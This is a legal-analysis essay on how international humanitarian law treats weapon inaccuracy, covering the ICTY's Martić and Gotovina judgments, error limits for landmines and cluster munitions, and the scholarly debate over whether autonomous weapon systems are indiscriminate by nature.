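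In the Milošević case, the judges inferred an intention to terrorise from the use of the modified air bomb itself. The crime of terror requires that spreading terror be the attacker's primary purpose, and the Galić trial judges had held that recklessness is not enough. A commander who fires a bomb without being able to say where it will land shows at least that he does not care who dies, but on the face of it, the bomb's inaccuracy alone would not prove that his main purpose was to spread terror. The Milošević judges had other evidence of that purpose, including the corps's knowledge of the bomb's nature, the number of deaths and the gravity of the injuries.

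Indifference can be enough to convict someone of the lesser crime of attacking civilians. The Case Matrix Network quotes the judges who tried Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb political leader, as saying in 2016 that wilfulness covers recklessness but not negligence. Higgins had drawn a slightly different line in 1996, when she considered whether an attacker who knows that civilians will die therefore intends to attack them. She concluded that the law had never treated incidental harm from conventional weapons as intended, so long as it was proportionate.

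The ban on indiscriminate weapons does not depend on the user's intent, but this is easy to forget once inaccuracy becomes evidence of intent. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor came close to treating an inaccurate weapon as unlawful only when its user has bad intentions. The United Kingdom had admitted to contributing unguided cluster bombs, and the committee had to explain why the Rule 61 decision in Martić did not lead to an investigation. According to Bonomy, its main answer was that Martić had meant to attack the people of Zagreb, and that nothing indicated NATO had used cluster bombs in that way. This is a reasonable answer about criminal guilt, but it does not address whether the weapon itself was lawful. The committee reported in 2000, before the trial judges in Martić had held that military targets in Zagreb were irrelevant.

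The inference also works poorly for software. It works for a rocket because it rules out the innocent explanation. An officer who knows that a rocket lands anywhere within a kilometre cannot sensibly claim to have been aiming at one ministry. But an officer who launches an autonomous munition to search for armoured vehicles, knowing that it sometimes mistakes buses for them, can sensibly claim to have wanted to destroy only armoured vehicles. The munition's errors are not evidence that the officer wanted to hit buses, though they may show recklessness if they are frequent enough and the officer knew how frequent they were. Courts that treat a weapon's inaccuracy only as evidence of the user's state of mind would therefore miss many unreliable systems that they might have caught if the unreliability had come from bad ballistics.

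In the Kupreškić case, about a massacre in the Bosnian village of Ahmići, the trial judges considered repeated attacks on military objectives that each fall in the grey area between lawful and unlawful. They said the cumulative effect of such attacks may make the whole series unlawful, because the pattern endangers civilians excessively. Bonomy extends this to repeated use of the same type of weapon, arguing that planners who have seen the consequences of one attack are on notice for the next. The judges made the remark in a general discussion and did not say how many doubtful strikes are too many. But their reasoning allows a court to look at a series of errors as a whole, which suits a machine that makes the same mistake every time better than an inquiry into each strike would.

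## Attempts to put a number on unacceptable inaccuracy

The general rules of IHL contain no figure for how often, or by how much, a weapon may miss, but courts and governments have set numerical limits on a few occasions. An ICTY trial chamber allowed Croatian gunners a 200-metre margin of error, which the appeal judges unanimously rejected. In 1996 governments agreed on maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines, and a year later most of the world's states signed a treaty banning the mines altogether. For cluster munitions, most governments chose a list of design features, while the United States adopted a maximum failure rate and later dropped it.

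### Two hundred metres at Knin

In August 1995 the Croatian army launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina, the Serb territory that Milan Martić led. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the offensive. On 2 August he ordered the artillery to strike the enemy's front line, command posts and firing positions, and to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". On 4 and 5 August his forces fired at least 900 shells and rockets at Knin, the Krajina's capital.

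Prosecutors accused Gotovina of joining a plan to drive the region's Serb civilians out for good, partly by shelling the towns. Read literally, the order made whole towns targets. Gotovina's chief of artillery, Marko Rajčić, testified that it meant particular targets inside the towns, which the army had already plotted. In its trial judgment, the ICTY (2011) tried to settle the matter by looking at where the shells landed. The judges needed to know how far a shell could stray from its target so they could tell a miss from a deliberate shot at a house.

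Three witnesses gave figures for artillery accuracy. Harry Konings, a Dutch officer and artillery expert, described a 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres. Factors inside the gun and shell could move the point of impact by up to 55 metres, and each outside factor, such as wind, air temperature, air density or muzzle velocity, could move it by another 18 to 60 metres. Rajčić said the army's 130-millimetre gun, at 26 kilometres, had an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance and much less sideways. Andrew Leslie, who had been chief of staff of the UN force in Knin, thought a first shot within 400 metres of the target would be "acceptable".

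The judges said the error was difficult to determine because they had not received detailed evidence about the outside factors. They gave little weight to Leslie's figure, since he had not appeared as an artillery expert and had not explained it. They then found it reasonable to treat every projectile that landed within 200 metres of an identified target as having been fired at that target.

They showed no calculation, but Konings's figures can produce a number of that order. If the four outside factors he named each added their full 60 metres in the same direction as the internal error, the total would be 295 metres. If the errors were independent and partly cancelled, combining them in the usual way (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives about 130 metres. So 200 metres is a fair guess for a gun 14.5 kilometres away, but the guns and rocket launchers at Knin were 18 to 27 kilometres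 away.

In Knin the judges drew the 200-metre circle around each of ten places that the Croatian army had listed as targets, including the Serb army's headquarters, two barracks, the police station, a road junction and Martić's home. Shells that landed inside a circle did not count against Gotovina. The judges could identify at least 50 projectiles that had landed outside the circles. About 40 had landed near a building that European monitors used, roughly 300 metres from the nearest target, and one had damaged a house at a similar distance. Another had landed 350 metres from a target, four close to the hospital at 450 metres and one near the cemetery at 700 metres. Three more had hit an empty field opposite the UN compound. The judges concluded that too many projectiles had landed too far from the targets, in too many parts of the town, for them to be misses, and that the gunners had deliberately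 fired at civilian areas. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18.

The choice of 200 metres mattered because most of the suspicious projectiles in Knin had landed about 300 metres from a target. Under Leslie's 400-metre standard, those would have counted as possible misses. Gotovina's lawyers told the appeal judges that only 13 impacts lay beyond 400 metres, and the prosecution did not rebut this.

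The lawyers also argued that only 5 per cent of more than 1,205 projectiles had landed outside the judges' 200-metre limit, according to tportal's *Gotovina defence*, a Croatian news report. But *Hardly the Tadić of Targeting* (Ariav 2015) points out that the court had established where only 154 projectiles landed. A defence expert put about 57 of those, or 37 per cent, beyond 200 metres. Neither percentage is reliable. The first is right only if every unlocated projectile landed within the limit. The second is right only if the located projectiles were typical, but people were perhaps more likely to record a shell beside the monitors' building than one inside a barracks.

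The judges used the 200-metre figure to infer what the gunners had intended, not to limit how inaccurate a weapon may be. A less accurate gun therefore helps the accused, because inaccuracy can explain more of the stray shells. The trial judges seem to have noticed this, since they wrote in a footnote that if inaccurate weapons had caused the impacts up to 700 metres away, somebody would have to consider whether an army may use such weapons against specific targets in a town at all. They did not need to answer that question because they had decided that the gunners fired there on purpose. They also found, relying mainly on a defence expert's evidence, that using rocket launchers against Knin had not been inherently indiscriminate, although the launchers were less accurate than the guns.

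### The appeal

In the appeal judgment of 16 November 2012, all five judges agreed that the trial chamber had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre standard. The ICTY (2012) found no indication in the trial judgment that any of the evidence pointed to 200 metres. Konings had described a shorter range and said that errors grow with distance. Rajčić's estimate was far below 200 metres, and he, like Leslie, did not seem to have considered the outside factors, which was one of the trial judges' reasons for discounting Leslie's evidence. Only Leslie had given any figure for the rocket launchers.

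The appeal judges also objected that the trial chamber had used one figure for all four towns. The distance from gun to town varied by as much as eight kilometres, and for Obrovac the trial judges had made no finding about which weapons the army used or where it fired them from. The appeal judges accepted that the prosecution had failed to supply the technical evidence, but did not think this entitled a court to fill the gap.

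By three votes to two, with Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissenting, the judges overturned the finding that the shelling was unlawful and acquitted both generals. The majority reasoned that without an established margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. In Knin, some crews might also have been firing at military vehicles moving through the town, so the majority would not draw conclusions even from the impacts farthest from identified targets. The prosecution had argued that an error of 700 or 800 metres would be unreasonable by any standard.

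That step is much easier to criticise than the rejection of the figure. Showing that 200 metres was the wrong limit does not show that the right one cannot be known. *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač*, a commentary in the Cambridge International Law Journal, criticises the majority for not re-examining the impact evidence and agrees with Agius that the judges should have weighed all of the evidence together. A court could have asked whether the largest margin of error given by any witness could explain the shells near the hospital and the cemetery.

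The majority accepted that the guns might have had a "much broader range of error" than 200 metres, but nobody asked whether an army may fire such guns into a town. The appeal judges said in a footnote that they took no position on whether weapons with particular error ranges would be lawful. Another footnote, in the reprint *The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (2013), describes the prosecution's remarks about artillery as too vague to amount to an argument that any of it was inherently indiscriminate. Four years earlier the same tribunal had upheld the finding that Martić's rockets, with an error of about a kilometre, could not hit specific targets in Zagreb. Ariav calls the Gotovina judgments a missed opportunity, partly because neither chamber explained how IHL and criminal law fit together.

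The appeal judges required evidence for any margin of error, tied to the weapon, the distance and the conditions, but they did not rule out using one. A figure that meets this standard will apply to one gun firing on one day, and a court in another case would have to establish a new one.

### Mines that have to disable themselves

States can agree on a number without deriving it from evidence, as they did in *Amended Protocol II* (1996, text available from the UN Mine Action Service), the revised CCW rules on mines. The figures apply to anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance by aircraft, artillery or rocket. Soldiers who scatter mines this way can hardly fence the area or record where each mine lies.

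Such a mine must have a self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up after a set time, and a back-up that makes it harmless when a component such as a battery irreversibly runs out. Under the technical annex, manufacturers must design and build the mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With the back-up, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

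If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to ten may still be live after four months. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 mines the first one missed. That is harder if the two failures are related, for instance if cold both stops the timer and slows the draining of the battery.

The tests measure how reliably the mine stops being dangerous, not whom it injures while it is live. On its second day, a mine that meets both limits will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. The negotiators assumed that the mine could not tell the two apart, and limited how long it would stay live. The protocol also keeps the ban on indiscriminate use, so a mine within the numerical limits can still be part of an unlawful attack.

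The states that make and use the mines do the measuring. The annex does not specify how many mines to test, in what soil or at what temperature, and no inspector checks the results. Each party reports every year and may include the steps it has taken to meet the technical requirements. Because the limits apply to a mine's design and construction, it is unclear whether a state breaks the rule when a properly designed batch performs badly in mud.

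The protocol also contained large exceptions. Soldiers could still lay long-lived mines by hand if they marked, fenced and guarded the area and cleared it before leaving. A state could put off the limits for its older mines for up to nine years after the protocol came into force. Belarus made a declaration under that clause in March 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

In 1997 most states went further and agreed in Ottawa to ban all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. They explained in the preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, that these mines "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", mostly civilians and especially children, and block economic recovery and the return of refugees for years afterwards. Mines already in the ground were causing that harm, so a limit on the failure rate of new mines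 would have done little to reduce it.

The design of the 1996 rules suggests other reasons for preferring a ban. A farmer who knows that at most one mine in 1,000 is live still cannot plough the field, and a clearance team has to treat every dud as if it might explode. Violations are also much easier to prove under a ban, because any newly laid mine is a violation, whereas proving a breach of the protocol requires knowing the failure rate of the whole type.

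A ban gives up whatever military value the better-designed mines had, and some governments thought that was too much to lose. The United States, which relied on self-destructing mines, never joined. Poland's withdrawal took effect in February 2026, according to an item listed alongside Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania's departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers*.

### Counting and weighing submunitions

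Cluster munitions such as the Orkan rocket endanger civilians during an attack because their submunitions, or bomblets, spread over a wide area. They also endanger civilians for years afterwards because some submunitions do not explode on landing and can go off when somebody disturbs them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons.

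The definition excludes weapons with submunitions if they meet five conditions. According to the treaty text in the UK government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), the munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The stated purpose of these conditions is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains that a weapon that meets only four of the five is still banned. The Orkan rocket would fail the first condition because it carries 288 bomblets.

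The list contains no error rate. The negotiators used conditions on construction instead of a performance test, which would take many firings. An inspector can check most of the conditions by taking one munition apart, counting the submunitions and weighing one. The limits are somewhat arbitrary, since a weapon with ten submunitions differs little from one with nine. A badly made weapon could also satisfy all five conditions.

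The condition about detecting a target is unusual because it counts sensor-based target selection in a weapon's favour. An artillery shell of the exempt kind, such as the German SMArt 155, releases two submunitions that scan the ground with heat and radar sensors and fire at any vehicle they detect. Because the gun crew chooses only the area and the submunition's sensors select the vehicle, it is an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition. In 2008 the alternative was a weapon that exploded wherever it fell, so a sensor that picked out one vehicle looked like a clear improvement.

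The exemption is weaker support for autonomous weapons than it seems. The treaty requires each submunition to engage a single "target object" but does not require that object to be a military objective, so a submunition that detected and hit a bus would still have met this condition. The negotiators also required small numbers of submunitions and two ways of disabling duds, rather than relying on sensors alone. The treaty shows that states will accept a machine selecting its own targets when other features limit the damage it can do, but it gives little guidance on how often the machine may be wrong.

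The United States did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions and set a maximum failure rate instead. Under a policy that Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved in June 2008, American forces would stop using, after 2018, any cluster munition that left more than 1 per cent of its submunitions unexploded. At that rate, a rocket carrying as many submunitions as the Orkan would leave about three duds, and a barrage of 100 would leave nearly 300. A low failure rate can therefore still leave many duds on the ground, whereas the convention's limit of nine submunitions per munition caps the number each munition can leave.

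In November 2017, a year before the deadline, the Pentagon reversed the policy and allowed commanders to keep using the older stocks until the forces had enough of a more reliable replacement. The government dropped the 1 per cent limit because it was inconvenient, not because it was impossible to measure, and could do so by memorandum because the limit was only a policy. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025).

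A state can also leave the treaty, though this is slower and more public. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. At least 47 countries condemned the move, and the ICRC observed that no state had previously renounced a global humanitarian treaty. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Lithuanian officials promised technical measures to ensure that the munitions detonate. In effect, the government went back from a ban to a promise about failure rates, this time without stating a rate.

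The convention had 112 parties by September 2026, and another 12 states had signed but not ratified it, according to Mines Action Canada. The parties held their third review conference in Laos that month (Xinhua, *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos*, 2026). Vanuatu had joined a year earlier. Russia and Ukraine, which have both used cluster munitions in their war, have not joined the convention. In 2025 the weapons killed or injured 1,063 people worldwide, the second-highest total since monitoring began, according to the charity Humanity & Inclusion (2026).

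### Whether targeting software could have a limit

The mine limits were workable partly because they concern a single physical event, and testers can count how many mines have destroyed themselves after 30 days. A target-recognition system fails by mistaking one thing for another, so testers can score it only if they know what each thing was. This is usually simple for warships, radars and tanks, but for a building it may depend on what people were doing inside at the time. In the Knin case, the judges had to decide whether a railway station, a post office and a road junction were lawful targets before they could measure any distances, and for all three they could say only that the army may have believed so in good faith. A fixed error limit is therefore much more realistic for a system with a narrow target profile than for one that has to judge how people are using a building.

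Testers also have to be able to repeat the test under the conditions that matter. A manufacturer can lay 1,000 mines in wet soil and another 1,000 in sand. Artillery accuracy depends on more conditions, and the trial judges in Gotovina went wrong partly by ignoring them. The accuracy of recognition software depends on still more, including which vehicles local civilians drive. A reviewer who measured a false positive rate at one test range and applied it everywhere would repeat the judges' mistake of using 200 metres for four different towns. Software is easier to retest than a fuse because a tester can run the same recorded scenes through each new version with almost no effort, but those runs don't show how it would handle scenes that nobody recorded.

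The last condition is that states agree on the number. The 10 per cent limit in the mine protocol is no better explained than the 200 metres in the Gotovina trial judgment, but no defendant could have it struck down for lack of evidence, because states had accepted it as the rule. No treaty in force sets an error limit for target recognition. Until one does, any court that wants a figure will have to derive it from the evidence in its own case, as the Gotovina appeal judges required.

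If governments want a number for autonomous weapon systems, the cluster munitions treaty may be a better model than an error rate. They could limit how many targets a system may strike after each launch, which kinds of object its target profile may include, or how long it may search before it disables itself. An inspector could check these limits without deciding what counts as a mistake. The limit on search time could take the same form as the mine rule, because inspectors could count how many loitering munitions had disabled themselves. Such limits would reduce the harm from a system that mistakes buses for troop carriers, but a system that made that mistake every time could still comply.

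## Which uses count: any lawful use, or normal use

The judges in the Martić case did not have to decide whether the Orkan rocket was unlawful everywhere, because they were judging only two salvos at one city. A government deciding whether to buy a munition has to consider future uses, some of which would be lawful and some not. Lawyers disagree about which of those uses determine whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and much of the legal argument about autonomous weapon systems since 2012 depends on that question.

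On one reading, any lawful use counts, so a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it has none. A single setting where a user could fire it without breaking IHL is enough to clear it, even if nobody ever fights there. On the normal-use reading, the weapon must be capable of lawful use in the circumstances where armed forces intend or are likely to use it, and a lawful use elsewhere is not enough.

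The two readings agree about many weapons. Nobody can aim a bomb hanging from a balloon, so it fails under both, and a rifle passes under both. They differ over weapons that work in some places and not in others, as anything that relies on sensors and software usually does. The disagreement is older than robotic weapons. Judge Higgins described a 1973 view that a weapon is indiscriminate if armies commonly use it in a way that strikes civilians and combatants alike, which is an early form of the normal-use reading.

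### The empty desert

*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch 2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired any. It concluded that such robots appeared to be incapable of following the rules on distinction and proportionality. *Making the Case* (Human Rights Watch 2016) gives the reasoning more fully. It argues that soldiers tell fighters from civilians by judging a person's intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which a machine programmed in advance cannot do, and that many modern fighters try to look like civilians. This argument assumes that civilians are present on the battlefield.

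Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch within three months in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013). Later that year, Schmitt and Thurnher expanded the reply in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that Human Rights Watch had conflated the rules on weapons themselves with the rules on how they are used.

Schmitt and Thurnher's main example is the Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Crimes of War lists it among the weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree, because Iraq could have fired Scuds at troops in open desert, and some did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. They consider launching Scuds towards cities "undeniably unlawful", because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit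 the military objectives there reliably, but they attribute the illegality to that use rather than to the weapon itself.

They then applied the same reasoning to software. An autonomous weapon system that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant could still be lawful, because some battlefields have no civilians. An army could send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a navy could launch it from warships on the high seas, far from any shipping route. Using it along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

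This argument holds even if Human Rights Watch is right on every technical point, because a machine that fired at anything large and warm would still harm no civilians where there were none. Schmitt and Thurnher also disputed the technical point, arguing that sensors can measure an object's shape, speed, material and type of propulsion, and can observe it for a long time before anyone has to fire.

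Schmitt added that if fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law, as supporters of a ban claimed, customary law would already prohibit them and a new treaty would be unnecessary. The logic is sound, but under customary law somebody has to show, system by system, that a weapon cannot comply, usually with test data that only its owner has. A treaty banning the whole class would remove that burden, as the treaty on anti-personnel mines did.

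In 2016, Human Rights Watch replied to the desert example that one can almost always describe a hypothetical case in which a widely condemned weapon would be lawful. Before 2008, defenders of cluster munitions said that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target alone in an unpopulated desert. But armies used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch argued that once forces have a weapon in their stockpile, they rarely limit its use to the cases its defenders had in mind.

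The history of cluster munitions is good evidence of how armies use the weapons they own, but weaker evidence of what the general rule means. Most states dealt with cluster munitions by writing a treaty, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought the general rule already banned them. The prediction that armies will use autonomous weapons with fewer limits has support from people who drew other conclusions. The ICRC observes that armies have used mines with far less restraint than newer autonomous weapon systems, but that they are loosening the limits on where they use the newer systems and what they target. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) oppose a ban in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but they also expect technical progress to lead armies to use these weapons in places where civilians live.

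Some advocates of a ban do not base their case on machine error. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, argues that law and ethics require a human being to make the decision to kill, close to the time of the killing. Using a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still break that requirement. Her argument therefore does not depend on which uses count, but it also does not help decide when a machine is too unreliable to deploy.

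### Intended use

Schmitt and Thurnher qualify the rule three pages after the desert example for which later writers mostly remember them. They write that an autonomous weapon system is indiscriminate in itself only if, "given its intended use", there are no circumstances in which anyone can use it discriminately. They describe an anti-personnel system that a state develops for fighting in towns, where soldiers and civilians mix. If its sensors and software are not good enough to tell soldiers from civilians, the system is unlawful in itself, even if it would be harmless in the Sahara.

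They also consider the opposite case, a system that cannot tell soldiers from civilians but whose owner plans to use it only where there are no civilians. Such a system is not unlawful in itself, provided its owner can confine it to such a place, either because it cannot fly far or because an operator sets its boundaries. They think the owner must arguably be able to limit its running time as well, since few places stay free of civilians for long. In the legal review of new weapons, they say, the reviewer should look only at the weapon's "intended, not possible, use".

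These passages belong to the normal-use reading, and they are hard to reconcile with the case of the Scud. If only intended use counts, Iraq's purpose in acquiring Scuds matters far more than the fact that it could have fired them at troops in the desert. One could resolve this by saying that an army missile's intended targets are bases and troop concentrations, and that Iraq departed from this use when it fired at cities. But then a government that bought the same missile to threaten a neighbour's capital would own a weapon that was unlawful in itself. Schmitt and Thurnher do not say whether they accept this.

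They also say in a footnote that many of the unguided bombs that aircraft dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because the ban becomes stricter as weapons become more accurate. This too makes sense only if the test is normal use. An air force could have dropped any of those bombs on a tank formation in an empty desert in 1943, and it still could. If a single lawful use were enough, more accurate bombs would not change the legal status of the old ones.

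Anderson, Reisner and Waxman put the rule in similar terms. Reisner had headed the Israeli army's international law department, and the three wrote mainly to defend autonomous weapons against a ban. They say a weapon is not indiscriminate by nature just because someone could use it where it cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, since that is true of nearly every weapon. In their view, the rule concerns the uses the weapon was designed for, which some authorities call its normal uses. They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

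Anderson and colleagues use this principle to exclude unusual misuses from the assessment, but it should also exclude unusual lawful uses. A soldier who fires into a crowd does not make rifles unlawful, and by the same reasoning a commander who happens to find an enemy column alone in the desert does not make a munition built for cities lawful. They do not draw that conclusion. They support their statement of the rule by quoting Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on the conduct of hostilities, who would ban only weapons that "cannot possibly maintain the distinction in any set of circumstances". That is the any-lawful-use reading, and it conflicts with the rule as they state it. They acknowledge in another note that lawyers debate how to determine a weapon's "nature".

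### Whether distinction concerns weapons at all

Schmitt thought a ban premature in 2013 because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. By the time Wood (2025) took up the argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, increasingly autonomous systems were widely used in the Russia-Ukraine war. Wood holds that the principle of distinction mainly regulates what combatants do with weapons, so it can limit when and where they use autonomous systems but cannot support a general ban on them, at least on those that exist now or soon will.

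Much of this is persuasive as an answer to people who condemn the whole class. A sensor could not reasonably mistake a civilian object for a warship, and a gun that shoots down missiles fires at things that are hostile by definition. Targets are also easier to identify in some wars than in others. When two regular armies fight, it is often enough to recognise a tank or a uniform. In a civil war, fighters and civilians may wear the same clothes and carry the same guns, in which case a soldier or a machine must often hold fire until someone takes part in the fighting.

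Wood's test case is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work in the building, and a few dozen people work in the office block next door. Wood stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

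Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the law would require the attacker to choose the drone, because attackers must minimise civilian harm. One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, whereas the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks. The commander has directed the drone at the command centre, the drone executes a process, and the cleaner is an incidental casualty in either case. Nobody calls a bomb indiscriminate just because it cannot distinguish civilians from military targets.

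The drone would kill four people instead of ten, and a reading of the law that required the attacker to kill the larger number would need a strong defence. But Wood's answer depends on treating the raid as a single attack on a building. The ICRC regards each time an autonomous weapon system selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the system. On this view, commanders must make sure in advance that every strike the system might carry out would be lawful, and the shooting of the cleaner is an attack on a civilian that the commander foresaw. The ICRC concedes that opinions differ on what an attack is, and Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, does not settle the question.

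The command centre in the example is itself a military objective, so the commander can say what the drone is directed at, whatever it does once inside. Most uses of searching weapons lack such a target. If the commander instead released the same drone over a residential district to look for enemy fighters, the district would not be a military objective, and Article 51 forbids attackers to treat separate objectives in a town as one. Only the target profile would direct the drone at anything military. If the profile also fitted cleaners with mops, the drone would be misdirected, and the commander could not name a building as the target instead.

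Wood accepts that IHL prohibits weapons that nobody can use discriminately. But for a limited system, Wood would ask only whether it is good enough for a given mission, not whether it is too limited to use at all. In practice this amounts to the any-lawful-use reading, because nearly every limited system will suit some mission.

### The ICRC's standard

The most demanding test comes from the ICRC's position paper, first published in October 2025. Under this test, an autonomous weapon system avoids the ban on indiscriminate weapons only if it is capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances". The ICRC also thinks some opaque or self-modifying systems would fail, because their users could not foresee what the systems would strike.

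The word "all" in the ICRC's formula separates it from other tests based on normal use. Suppose an army expects to launch a type of loitering munition 95 times over open farmland and five times over villages, where it cannot tell lorries from troop carriers. Anderson and colleagues would probably find the weapon lawful, because it was designed to attack armoured vehicles in open country, and would call the five village flights unlawful uses of it. It would fail the ICRC's test because the army expects the village flights too.

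The formula is somewhat less severe than it sounds, because it requires only that the weapon be capable of lawful use in each setting. The army might satisfy it by flying the munition over villages only after the inhabitants have left, or by having an operator approve each strike there. An army that could do neither would have to keep the munition away from villages or give it up.

The phrase about normal use appeared in the negotiations over Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, on legal reviews. According to a committee report that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, reviewers had to determine whether a weapon's "normal or expected use" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but the drafters did not expect them to foresee every possible misuse. A reviewer who finds a problem in only some of those circumstances can therefore recommend a restriction. The ICRC's formula applies the phrase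 to the ban itself, so a weapon that would be unlawful in some normal circumstances is prohibited. The ICRC cites no treaty or judgment for that step, which is a proposal about how to read the rule. States that prefer the Pentagon's test, which asks whether every use of the weapon would be expected to be illegal, have no obligation to adopt it.

### Four weapons under both readings

The practical difference is easiest to see with a weapon whose faults are familiar, such as the V-2. Germany fired this ballistic missile mainly at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945, and it usually landed kilometres from its aiming point.

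| Weapon | Any lawful use | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| V-2 missile | Passes: an army could fire it at a vast, isolated base | Fails: its owner built and used it to hit cities |
| Orkan rocket at its full range of 50 km | Passes: an army could fire it at troops in open country | Passes if the army plans to use it there; fails if it plans to fire at towns |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Passes | Passes, provided that the crew can switch off the automatic mode near civilian traffic |
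| Image-recognition munition for use over a city | Passes: it could hunt a tank formation in the desert | Fails unless it reliably tells military from civilian objects in city streets |

Every entry is the same under the any-lawful-use reading, which is the main reason to doubt that the reading is useful. The normal-use reading distinguishes between weapons, but for three of the four the answer depends on facts about the owner as well as the hardware. The Orkan is the hardest case. The Martić judges accepted that armies mainly use the rocket against soldiers and armoured vehicles, which suggests that it passes. The Krajina army's decision to move it within range of Zagreb could then count either as a misuse or as a new normal use. Range also complicates the answer. A crew can drive closer and shoot more accurately, so "the Orkan at full range" is arguably a way of using the weapon rather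 than a weapon in itself.

### The case against counting any lawful use

Almost any weapon can pass the any-lawful-use reading, which is its weakness. If half of all V-2s landed within five kilometres of the aiming point, and they scattered in the usual bell-shaped way, about nine in ten would land within nine kilometres. Aimed at the centre of a desert base 18 kilometres across, nine in ten would therefore land inside it. Few armies have built such a base, but some training grounds are that large, and the reading requires only that a lawful use be possible.

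Taken literally, the "any lawful use" test would allow biological weapons too, because an attacker could release a disease on an enemy garrison on an otherwise uninhabited island and blockade the island until the outbreak was over. Yet Schmitt and Thurnher give contagion as the standard example of a weapon that is unlawful because of its effects, and Anderson and colleagues agree. So even the scholars whom opponents cite for the permissive reading consider what would realistically happen if germs were used, and they need a reason not to do the same for missiles and software.

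The best argument for the any-lawful-use reading is that it leaves civilians no less protected. Firing a V-2 at London would already break the rule against indiscriminate attacks, as firing the Orkan at Zagreb did. Banning the weapon itself would only add a ban on firing it at a military base in the desert, where it would harm no civilians. If states want to give up a weapon entirely because they don't trust one another to use it only in such places, they can write a treaty, as they did with mines and cluster munitions.

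This answer is strong for old-fashioned missiles, whose scatter is obvious to people in the target area, but weaker for software. Investigators could prove how inaccurate the Orkan was because they had its firing tables. They would find it much harder to prove that a munition could not tell buses from troop carriers in a particular city, since one burnt-out bus could equally be the result of a rare mistake by a good system. A commander cannot easily tell either. If the law applies only once an attack takes place, the designers and reviewers, who are best placed to know the system's faults, have no clear duty to stop the attack. They may have to review the weapon and note the circumstances in which its use would be unlawful, but a restriction in an unpublished memorandum protects civilians only as long as the state chooses to observe it.

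### The case against normal use

The normal-use reading also has a problem, because it makes a weapon's nature depend on what its owner expects to do with it. Suppose two states buy identical munitions, one for use on an uninhabited border and the other for street fighting. The same weapon would be lawful for the first state and indiscriminate by nature for the second, and its status would change if one state sold its stock to the other. The ban is supposed to apply whatever the user intends. If a state can satisfy it by writing "for use in unpopulated areas" on a form, the weapon's legality depends on an intention that the state itself declares.

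The objection confuses two kinds of intention. The ban disregards the commander's aim on the day, such as the wish to hit only the headquarters and spare the hospital, but the normal-use reading considers the institution's settled plan for the weapon, together with what any informed observer would predict. Outsiders can investigate that plan without knowing anyone's private thoughts, by looking at the weapon's range and warhead, the training manuals, the units that receive it and the places where those units are likely to fight. States already accept a test of this kind for blinding lasers. "Expected" also need not mean "expected by the owner". If an army says that its munition is for deserts but issues it to a brigade that garrisons a city, the expected use is in the city.

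Human Rights Watch's argument about cluster munitions is a good reason to count the uses that past practice makes likely, even when the weapon's owner disclaims them. It does not prove that the general rule already prohibits a weapon with some lawful use. How much past practice should count is still unclear. A court that relied too heavily on it could rule artillery unlawful, because armies have fired artillery into towns in most modern wars.

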